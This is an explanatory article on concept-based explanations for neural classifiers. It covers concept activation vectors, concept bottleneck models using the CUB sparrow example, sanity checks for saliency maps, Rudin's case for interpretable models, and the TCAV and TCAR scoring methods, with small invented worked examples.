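# Concept-based explanations for neural classifiers

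## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning classifier's decision in terms of properties that people can name and recognize, such as "striped chest" or "white throat" for a photograph of a bird. The classifier's own computations are much harder to interpret, because they turn a grid of pixel values into long lists of numbers that have no names. Concept-based methods are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to let people inspect how complex models make decisions.

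Researchers have used the word "concept" loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that includes a color, an object or "even an idea", and sorts the field's usage into four kinds. Some concepts are attributes that people define in advance, such as a beak. Others are clusters of similar samples that a network has formed during training, such as green birds. A third kind is the prototype, which is a typical example or part of one, such as the hooked beak of a particular parrot. The newest kind is a fragment of a text description, such as "a bird with bright feathers". A narrower definition is more useful for explanation. It treats a concept as a property of an input that people can name and recognize, and that several inputs can share. A cluster of images fits this definition once somebody has worked out what its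 members have in common.

### Classifiers, activations and directions

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to the name of a species. A neural classifier does this in stages called layers. A typical layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labeled examples until the final output matches the labels well. In an ordinary network, nobody chooses what the numbers in the intermediate layers represent.

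An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose there were only three. Each photograph's activation would then be a point in three-dimensional space. A property such as stripes may correspond to a direction in that space, so that points further along the direction tend to belong to birds with more visible stripes. The direction is also a list of three numbers. Multiplying its entries by the matching entries of an activation and adding the results gives the dot product, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

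Take (1, −1, 2) as a made-up direction for "striped chest". A photograph with the activation (2, 1, 3) gets

2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 7,

and a photograph with the activation (1, 4, 0) gets 1 − 4 + 0 = −3. A linear classifier does this sum and compares it with a threshold. With the threshold at zero, it puts the first bird among the striped ones and the second among the rest. The boundary between the two groups is a flat plane at right angles to the direction.

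The standard way to find a concept's direction, as described in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), is to feed a network images with and without the concept, collect the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called a concept activation vector.

### Two sparrows

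Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow are small brown birds that a beginner can easily confuse. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a classifier to tell them apart, as part of an experiment on whether concept explanations help people decide. The classifier uses six features. A warm-colored eyebrow, a warm-colored chest and plain sides point to Le Conte's sparrow. A crested head, a white throat and a striped chest point to the Savannah sparrow.

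The photographs come from CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, a collection used in much of the research on concepts. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 pictures of 200 species from the photo site Flickr. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a software library, lists 5,994 of them for training and 5,794 for testing. CUB is valuable here because of its labels. Paid online workers marked the location of 15 body parts and the presence or absence of 312 attributes, such as each of 15 possible belly colors. Wah and colleagues took the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. They chose birds partly because the species are hard to tell apart, and they note that many sparrow species look almost the same even to experts.

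The labels are numerous but less reliable than they might seem, because each attribute label came from a single worker, usually not a birder, and one worker's "red" belly could be another's "rufous". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used a majority vote to reduce this noise. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, it labelled every crow as having black wings. It then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. The vote removes much of the noise, but the resulting labels describe the species and can be wrong for a particular picture. A sparrow photographed from behind is still labelled as having a striped chest, and males, females and young birds of one species all get the same labels.

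Bogani and colleagues display the explanation for one photograph as six boxes under the image, blue for features the model detected and gray for those it did not, with the predicted species below. A linear classifier with six weights and a threshold of zero makes the prediction from these features. The following table shows the calculation for a Savannah sparrow whose striped chest the model fails to detect. The weights are invented round numbers, and each feature is coded as +1 if detected and −1 if not. The classifier predicts Savannah if the weighted total is positive and Le Conte's if it is negative.

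| Feature | Box | Score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-colored eyebrow | blue | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Warm-colored chest | gray | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Plain sides | gray | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Crested head | gray | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White throat | blue | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Striped chest | gray | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | −1 |

The answer, Le Conte's sparrow, is wrong. A person looking at the picture can see the stripes, notice the gray box and find the cause of the error. If the last score is changed to +1, the total becomes 3 and the answer becomes Savannah.

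The boxes simplify the model's scores, which are fractions between −1 and +1, by showing only whether each score is above or below zero. Two photographs can therefore have identical boxes but different predicted species, as Bogani and colleagues warned their participants.

A concept-based explanation can relate concepts to a class. Poeta and colleagues distinguish this kind from two others in the literature. One ties a concept to a single unit inside the network, such as one that responds strongly to beaks. The other shows the concept visually, for example through the image regions that best match it.

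### Explaining a finished model, or building one around concepts

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that is already trained and wasn't designed to be explained. For example, someone with a working bird classifier may want to know how its output for a given species depends on beak shape or wing color. The method for finding a direction is post-hoc because it needs only the network's activations and a set of example images, and it doesn't change the network.

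By contrast, Bogani and colleagues designed the sparrow model as a concept bottleneck model, in which a first stage turns the image into concept scores and a second stage computes the species from those scores alone.

This difference affects how much we can conclude from an explanation. Lee and colleagues report a standing objection to classifiers fitted to a network's activations, which is that they may detect a mere correlation that the network itself does not use. A bird classifier could have a good direction for stripes in one of its layers and still decide by the color of the grass. In the sparrow model, the sum in the table is the last step of the computation, so the six scores certainly determined the answer. But how the first stage got from the pixels to "no striped chest" is as opaque as anything in an ordinary network, so Poeta and colleagues call such models transparent only "to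 some extent".

### What a concept means and how a model detects it

Every method, post-hoc or built-in, has to settle which concepts to use and how to detect them. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call the first concept semantics and the second concept grounding in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models. They observe that earlier work had mostly left the distinction implicit. Semantics covers the choice of concepts and the meaning of each, and produces a vocabulary, which is a list of names with descriptions that people can understand. Grounding links each concept to patterns in the data, and produces a procedure that computes a score for every concept from a new input.

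For the semantics in the sparrow example, Bogani and colleagues started with the 112 attributes that survived the majority vote. They kept those on which the two species differ, discarded the ones that seemed too open to interpretation, and defined the remaining six. For example, "warm-colored" means anything from yellow to orange, and "plain" means free of stripes, streaks and spots. For the grounding, they trained one detector per feature on 4,745 photographs of the other 198 species in CUB. They could use other species because concepts are shared properties, so a striped chest can be learned from birds that are not sparrows. A concept does not have to be a direction in activation space. They did not rely on flat boundaries for these detectors because they doubted that a plane in that space would separate striped chests from the rest.

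With the detectors' scores, the model identifies the species correctly in 81.4% of the test photographs. With CUB's own labels in place of those scores, the same six weights classify all 59 test photographs correctly. This perfect result was guaranteed, because the labels are the same for every bird of a species and Bogani and colleagues had picked features on which the two species differ. It therefore does not show that grounding accounts for the whole shortfall, or that six correct observations of each individual picture would be enough to classify it.

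A concept's semantics and grounding can also stop matching without anyone noticing. Bogani and colleagues took "brown crown", a color attribute and one of the six CUB attributes behind this model, and renamed it "crested head" to make it easier for participants, whom they told to look for a small tuft of raised feathers. The detector had learned from the brown-crown labels, so a participant who saw a blue "crested head" box was seeing the output of a brown-crown detector.

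Methods differ in whether they start with names for concepts or with patterns in the network's activations. Most early methods start with names. Experts, or in newer work a language model, write the vocabulary, and detectors are then built for it. This suits tasks where people already know which properties matter, as birdwatchers do, but works poorly when the images don't contain reliable evidence for a named concept. Other methods start with patterns. An algorithm looks for recurring structure in the activations, and a person or another model then tries to name each pattern. This can reveal properties that no expert thought to list, but it can also produce patterns that have no good name or that mix two properties people would keep separate.

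Many names-first methods use CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, instead of training detectors. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Both produce lists of numbers of the same length, so pictures and phrases can be treated as points in the same space. CLIP was trained to place pictures close to the texts that accompanied them. To score the phrase "a bird with a striped chest" against a photograph, one computes the cosine similarity of their lists, which is the dot product divided by the product of the lists' lengths (here, a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the photograph gives (1, 2, 2) and the phrase gives (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 8, both lengths are 3, and the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. The highest possible score is 1, when the two lists point in the same direction. This method can score any phrase as a concept without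 anyone labelling images for it. But the score measures how well the phrase and picture match overall, not the probability that the chest is striped. Bogani and colleagues used only CLIP's image network and trained their detectors on its activations with CUB's labels.

### From attributes to concepts

The idea is older than the current terms for it. In 2009, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling used attributes to identify animals, and Kumar and colleagues used them to identify faces. Attributes let a program recognize a class without training pictures of it. For example, a program trained without zebra pictures can label a zebra if it has detectors for stripes and hooves and a list of which animals have them. Wah and colleagues saw this research as one use for CUB.

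Neural networks trained to predict the class directly from pixels then overtook these systems in accuracy, according to Koh and colleagues, and attributes remained popular mainly where training examples were scarce. When Wah and colleagues released CUB, their baseline named the right species in 10.3% of whole, uncropped photographs. The ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained for comparison in 2020 was right about 82.5% of the time. The newer score may be somewhat inflated, because Caltech warns that CUB shares pictures with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which this network was first trained. But the gap is far too wide for the overlap to be the main reason.

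In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, a post-hoc method for networks that were already trained. In 2020, Koh and colleagues returned to the older design, used a modern network to predict the attributes, and named it the "concept bottleneck model". Of the papers on such models that Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. These counts show the trend but not the total, since they exclude post-hoc work and any bottleneck papers the survey left out. Knab and colleagues attribute part of the acceleration to language models and vision-language models, which made it easy to propose and detect concepts. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

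## Why explain with concepts, and why build them into the model

The sparrow model combines two choices, and each needs its own justification. Bogani and colleagues explain its predictions with concepts instead of pixels, and they make the model compute the species from those concepts instead of explaining a finished network afterwards. Someone who fits a concept activation vector to an ordinary trained network makes only the first choice.

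### What a saliency map shows

For images, the main alternative to concepts is the saliency map, a picture the same size as the input in which each pixel's brightness shows how much the corresponding input pixel matters to the prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient. A classifier computes a score h for each class, and the derivative ∂h/∂x measures how fast that score rises as a pixel's value x increases. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the Savannah sparrow score by 0.03, the derivative is 3. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels. Researchers often drop the signs before drawing the map, so a pixel with a derivative of −3 looks as bright as one with a derivative of 3.

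If a saliency map for a Savannah sparrow highlights the chest, the network could be responding to the chest's stripes, color or outline, and the map would look the same in each case. Poeta and colleagues describe this as the gap between where a network is looking and what it is seeing. In a more extreme example from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". She adds that papers tend to print only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem.

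*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of their 2018 paper on concept activation vectors, points out two further limits of saliency maps. Each map covers one picture, so someone who wants to know whether ears matter for cats in general has to compare many maps by eye. The user also can't choose a concept, such as ears, and test it directly. A concept score measures the influence of a named concept, and users can combine the results from every picture in a class.

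### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map can also look convincing without reflecting the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no trained model. They proposed two tests to detect methods whose maps don't reflect the model.

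In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, which broke the link between pictures and labels. They trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels, although it could only guess on new pictures, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In both tests, the maps should change a lot if they depend on what the network learned.

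The networks included Inception v3, which is a large photo classifier, and smaller classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing. One measure of similarity was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Plain gradient maps passed, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of a late layer. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM.

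Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies each pixel's total by how much the pixel changed. In the maps of one bird photograph, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once. The bird remained visible because the multiplication copies the shapes in the photograph into the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* and also found that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

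The tests soon drew criticism. An earlier workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for integrated gradients to the way the maps were compared. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit picture are black, and the method gives every black pixel a zero whatever the network has learned, so two maps automatically agree on most pixels. The correlation dropped to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same picture by two lists of random numbers. It dropped to zero when they kept the signs of the map values. The later version of the paper discusses these concerns and reports correlations both with and without signs.

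Guided Backprop's failure also depended on the task. A digit picture contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may correctly yield a map that highlights it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from the first group. Guided Backprop then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. On such tasks, it passed as well as the plain gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that an explanation must depend on the model, but they suspect the test is too weak to separate one method from another.

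Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) find in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomization test can rank methods in the wrong order. They took 1,000 photographs, replaced the regions that each map rated highest with blurred patches, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient on this measure. The randomization test misranks them partly because it favors noisy maps like the gradient's, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. Also, when only the upper layers are randomized, the parts of a picture that strongly activate the lower layers still tend to dominate the output, so an accurate map should keep showing them. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can only give a yes-or-no answer on whether a map responds to the model.

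Recent papers mostly use it in that limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. A small change can also be enough to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes two existing methods pass by comparing the gradients of all the class scores instead of using only one. But the test still catches real problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that cut a picture into patches before they query the model. On two of the networks, the local edge structure of their maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 after full randomization, because the outlines of the patches come from the picture.

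None of this is an argument for concepts as such, since the plain gradient, a pixel method, passed, and a concept method could fail. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) runs the first test on CRAFT, which extracts concepts from a network's activations, and finds that a random network produces drastically different concepts. CRAFT therefore passes, as several pixel methods do.

### The captioned pictures

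Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether people can tell from a map what a network relied on. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They then trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn the class from either the picture or the caption if every caption was correct, but only from the picture if every caption was random. They measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out which it relied on. All four networks relied more on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied between networks.

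Fifty paid online workers then judged maps from two of these networks, the one with no random captions and the one with only random captions. Each worker did six tasks for a single network, covering the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales and their own confidence on a five-point scale. Workers correctly judged which of the two was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer for a class and network, the other kind did not.

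This result is stronger evidence against saliency maps than the husky example. The caption was always in the same place, so a map that showed where the network's evidence was should have revealed whether the network used the picture or the caption. However, the experiment covered only three classes and two networks, and the workers were not specialists.

The experiment also did not test whether people do better with concepts. Kim and colleagues found that their concept scores, which measure how a class score responds to a named concept, closely matched the accuracy on caption-free pictures, but they did not show those scores to the workers. They had also supplied the two candidate concepts, "picture" and "caption", in advance, whereas in practice somebody has to think of the right candidate first. Rudin recounts a medical case in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their network was using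 the word "portable", which was printed on some x-rays and identified the type of machine. A saliency map can highlight such a word even if nobody has thought to look for it, but a list of medical concepts would not include it. The argument for concepts is therefore strongest when people already know which properties might matter.

### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

The argument for building readability into the model comes mainly from Rudin, who is concerned with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. The explanations she criticizes are second models meant to reproduce most of the black box's behavior.

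Rudin argues that if the second model matched the first completely, one could use it and throw the original away. If it does not match completely, it is wrong about the original for some inputs. When an explanation agrees with the original model 90% of the time, the person reading it can't tell whether the case at hand belongs to the other 10%. Rudin concludes that this person can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

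Even when a simple model gives the same answers as the original, it may reach them from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that U.S. courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race to the tool's scores and accused the tool of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never uses race could produce the same pattern. Rudin would call such a fitted model a summary of predictions, and not an explanation. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is its own calculation. She adds that an equally accurate readable model usually exists, so she recommends using one wherever the stakes are high.

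Rudin's dilemma is sound for explanations that imitate a whole model, but it is weaker against most concept methods, which don't try to do that. For example, a method might find that moving a network's activation along the "striped" direction raises its zebra score. That finding can be correct even though nobody could use it to classify a photograph. An explanation can be accurate without being complete, but the first half of the dilemma treats the two as the same. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may leave out so much that they make no sense, as with the husky and the flute. That has to be judged case by case. Her last step also doesn't follow, because a model's record on new data can be a reason to rely on its predictions even when every explanation of it is poor.

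### What building concepts in leaves unexplained

Rudin's argument fully supports the last step of the sparrow model, the weighted sum, but not the opaque stage that produces the scores. Poeta and colleagues note that elsewhere in explainable AI, "explainable by design" refers to models such as decision trees and linear models, in which a reader can follow every step. Concept models don't meet that standard. The "crested head" box actually represented a brown crown, so it misled anyone who took its name literally, even though the account of the sum was faithful. A score can also contain information about the class beyond the concept it is named for. Finding out why the model missed a striped chest would require a post-hoc method for the first stage.

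Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with light constraints on their form. Her own example for images, a network by Chen, Li and colleagues, lies somewhere between the two. It compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, it measures how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. The decision is actually based on these similarities. But the network also learned its measure of similarity, and the explanation doesn't state how two throats are alike. Named concepts have a practical advantage over these learned similarities because a person can overwrite a wrong concept score and recompute the answer.

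Building explanations into a model also requires being able to build the model. Kim and colleagues note that a new design can be costly for people who already have an accurate network in use. Some can't retrain it at all, for example because they don't have the training data, so a post-hoc method is their only choice. A post-hoc method also lets them ask about concepts that nobody considered during training. But outsiders who see only the outputs of a secret commercial model can't fit a concept direction, because that requires access to the activations.

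For high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests forbidding a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring its seller to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of this rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that few black boxes would then be deployed for such decisions. These rules would affect which models come into use, but a researcher who has to examine a black box already in use would still need post-hoc tools.

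### Whether a readable model must be less accurate

The rules also depend on finding readable models that are equally accurate, and much of the disagreement is about whether this is possible. The usual view is that making a model readable reduces its accuracy, because a constraint on the model's form can rule out the function that fits the data best, and because complex models can pick up subtle patterns that nobody has named. The history of image recognition supports this view, since networks trained directly on pixels overtook the early attribute systems.

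Rudin calls it a myth that a model must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. She notes that a widely seen graph of this trade-off, from the U.S. defense research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. In her experience, simple and complex methods perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results improved performance more, because it helped her team find and correct errors in the data. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit default, interpretable models did as well as black boxes.

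Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and three rules that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the rules have similar error rates, which is good evidence that the extra factors add little. It is weaker evidence about deep networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

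Rudin also gives a theoretical reason why it is plausible that a simple model can be accurate. A finite dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. The argument doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin concedes that finding it can be a very hard computational problem that also takes expert time. She considers the effort worthwhile when a flawed model could harm people.

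Most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images, where the raw inputs are pixels and the choice of algorithm matters much more. Her counterexample for images is the network of stored parts, which she reports is about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. A concept bottleneck model involves both kinds of input. It first has to compute concept scores from pixels. Predicting the class from those scores resembles working with Rudin's tables, so a simple calculation may well be enough. But a model that uses only the listed concepts can't use any other property that would help identify the class.

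## Testing a trained classifier for a named concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from Kim and colleagues, scores a named concept from 0 to 1. For example, it measures how consistently a network's zebra score rises as a picture's activation moves toward "striped".

### From example pictures to a score

The user first picks a layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for examples of the concept from its activations for random pictures. This gives the concept activation vector (CAV), v, which points toward the concept examples and is scaled to length 1. Let f(x) be the layer's activation for picture x, and let h(a) be the score for one class that the remaining layers compute from an activation a.

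1. For each picture of the class, compute how fast the class score changes as the activation moves along v. This rate is the directional derivative:

   S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

   Here ∇h, the gradient, is the list of derivatives of h with respect to each entry of the activation, and the dot stands for the dot product.
2. Report the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive:

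   TCAV score = (number of class pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of class pictures)

A score near 1 means a small step toward the concept raises the class score for almost every picture of the class. A score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. The count uses only the sign of S(x), so a tiny positive value counts as much as a large one. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for size.

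### Five zebra photographs

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, a and b, and the line 3a + 4b = 10 separates the striped examples, where 3a + 4b > 10, from the random ones. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to this line and has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the remaining layers compute the zebra score as h(a, b) = 10 + ab − a², whose gradient is (b − 2a, a). The table gives the result for five invented photographs of zebras.

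| Photograph | Activation | Gradient | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (−5, 3) | −0.6 | no |
| 4 | (1, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 5 | (4, 3) | (−5, 4) | 0.2 | yes |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. For the third photograph, a step of 0.1 along the CAV moves the activation from (3, 1) to (3.06, 1.08) and lowers the zebra score from 4 to about 3.94. The linear classifier still counts this photograph as striped, because 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 is 13, which is more than 10. A photograph can therefore be classified as having a concept even when moving its activation toward that concept lowers its class score.

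### Repeated runs and the significance test

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) because they test more than one hypothesis. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test ruled it out. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses the average score of CAVs fit to sets of random pictures as the baseline, rather than assuming that a meaningless direction scores 0.5.

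With hundreds of runs, a t-test can detect a very small difference, so an average of 0.52 might pass. Passing shows that the result is repeatable, but not that the effect is large or that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

### Zebras, aprons and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used photo classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception v3. Many results were unsurprising, such as the importance of "striped" for zebras, "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This fits an earlier finding that images generated to show what a network associates with dumbbells included an arm holding one. For this test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

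Other results revealed associations that the class names don't suggest. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", an association Stock and Cisse had already noticed by looking at examples. Nobody had trained either network to recognize gender or race. The racial association grew stronger toward the output, whereas textures such as stripes had an influence in earlier layers. These scores justify examining the training photographs, but they don't measure how many "ping-pong ball" predictions would change if the images showed different people.

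The zebra result is also narrower than it first appears. For many of these tests, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to separate stripes from other textures, such as dots, rather than from random pictures. The resulting CAV represents "striped rather than dotted". This makes similar concepts easier to compare, but the score then depends on which alternatives the user chose.

### The retinopathy model

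Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), and different signs matter at different grades.

At grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. The network differed from the doctors at grade 1, where a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high score. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1.

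Her interpretation gives a plausible cause for a known error in terms a specialist can act on. But it is one doctor's view, and Kim and colleagues did not reduce the influence of aneurysms to see whether the errors went away. The network's grade 1 score could rise with aneurysms even if the network confuses the two grades for some other reason.

### Readable, sensitive, used

We can make three claims about stripes in a zebra classifier. The weakest is that a layer's activations contain enough information to tell whether a picture has stripes. The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures is evidence for this. Kim and colleagues detected colors accurately in every layer, and detected objects and people more accurately in later layers.

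A stronger claim is that the zebra score is sensitive to the stripes direction. TCAV measures this sensitivity. The strongest claim is that the network used stripes to recognize the zebras it was shown. Sensitivity does not establish this, although *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the answer to whether a network uses a concept. A derivative describes the effect of a small change to the activation, not how the network arrived at its current score. Suppose a zebra score rises by one point per visible stripe up to five stripes and then stays flat. For a zebra with eight visible stripes, the derivative is zero, but removing all the stripes would lower the score by five points.

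To show that a classifier uses a concept, researchers have to change or control something. They can, for example, remove the stripes from pictures and measure how far the zebra score falls. The experiment with captioned pictures did this by removing the captions. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements for a similar purpose. Its pictures contain simple shapes with chosen colors and textures, and its classes are defined so that a network must use certain concepts to be accurate.

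### Concepts without a single direction

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object to the assumption that a flat boundary can separate a concept's examples from the rest. Their example is a network trained to distinguish tigers, zebras, lions and cows. This task does not require the network to put both striped species on the same side of a plane. In two dimensions, suppose tigers are clustered around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one species, but no straight line has tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other. A CAV for stripes would fail here, even though the activations distinguish striped animals from plain ones.

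Crabbé and van der Schaar solve this by representing a concept as a region instead of a direction. They start with a kernel, a function whose value is larger the closer two activations are. An activation's concept density is its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to the examples without it. They define the region by fitting a support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary using only some of the examples. Defining it as all the points with positive density would be slower, because evaluating the density takes longer the more examples there are. Their score for a class, TCAR, is the share of the class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region.

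Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with CAVs on handwritten digits, recordings of heartbeats and the CUB birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The regions detected concepts in new examples more accurately, especially in later layers. They also compared each class's score with the share of its examples that have the concept according to human labels. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds.

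The improvement in detection is real, but the correlations are not a fair test of the two scores. TCAR and the human labels both measure how often a concept is present, while TCAV measures whether the class score rises with it. All five zebras in the table are on the striped side of the line, so a TCAR score with that boundary would be 1, although the TCAV score is 0.8. TCAR doesn't use the class score, so it would stay the same if we replaced the network's last layers with ones that ignored stripes. But some of TCAV's low correlation does look like a fault. It associated yellow wings with American crows, and there is little reason for a crow score to rise with yellow wings.

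Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men. Classifiers applied to a late layer detected, with 90% to 100% accuracy, each of the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. They concluded that the network had learned the grades on its own. But doctors compute the grade from two numbers called Gleason scores, and both were among the network's inputs. The layer may just have preserved those two numbers, which would be enough for a classifier to recover the grade.

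### Directions that mix concepts

A CAV can also be accurate for the wrong reason. If most of the striped examples show animals on grass, a direction for grass will separate them from random pictures quite well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers designed to exploit such accidental correlations were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. It recommends testing directly whether a CAV matches its concept, for instance by checking how robust it is to changes in the pictures.

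A simpler check is to look at the pictures that a CAV ranks highest. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. This suggests that the CAV had picked up something about suits or ties.

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements to study what happens when two concepts occur together. They trained networks to recognize striped triangles, which they defined by texture and shape alone. When color and shape were unrelated in the training pictures, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" had a high score too. The network still recognized the striped triangles in all 2,374 test pictures that contained them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use color, and that the score for "red" was high only because the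 CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar.

The first part of this conclusion isn't established. The perfect result shows that the network didn't need color, but every red shape in this version was a triangle, so a network could also have used red as evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. The TCAV score can't distinguish a network that does this from one in which the two directions merely overlap.

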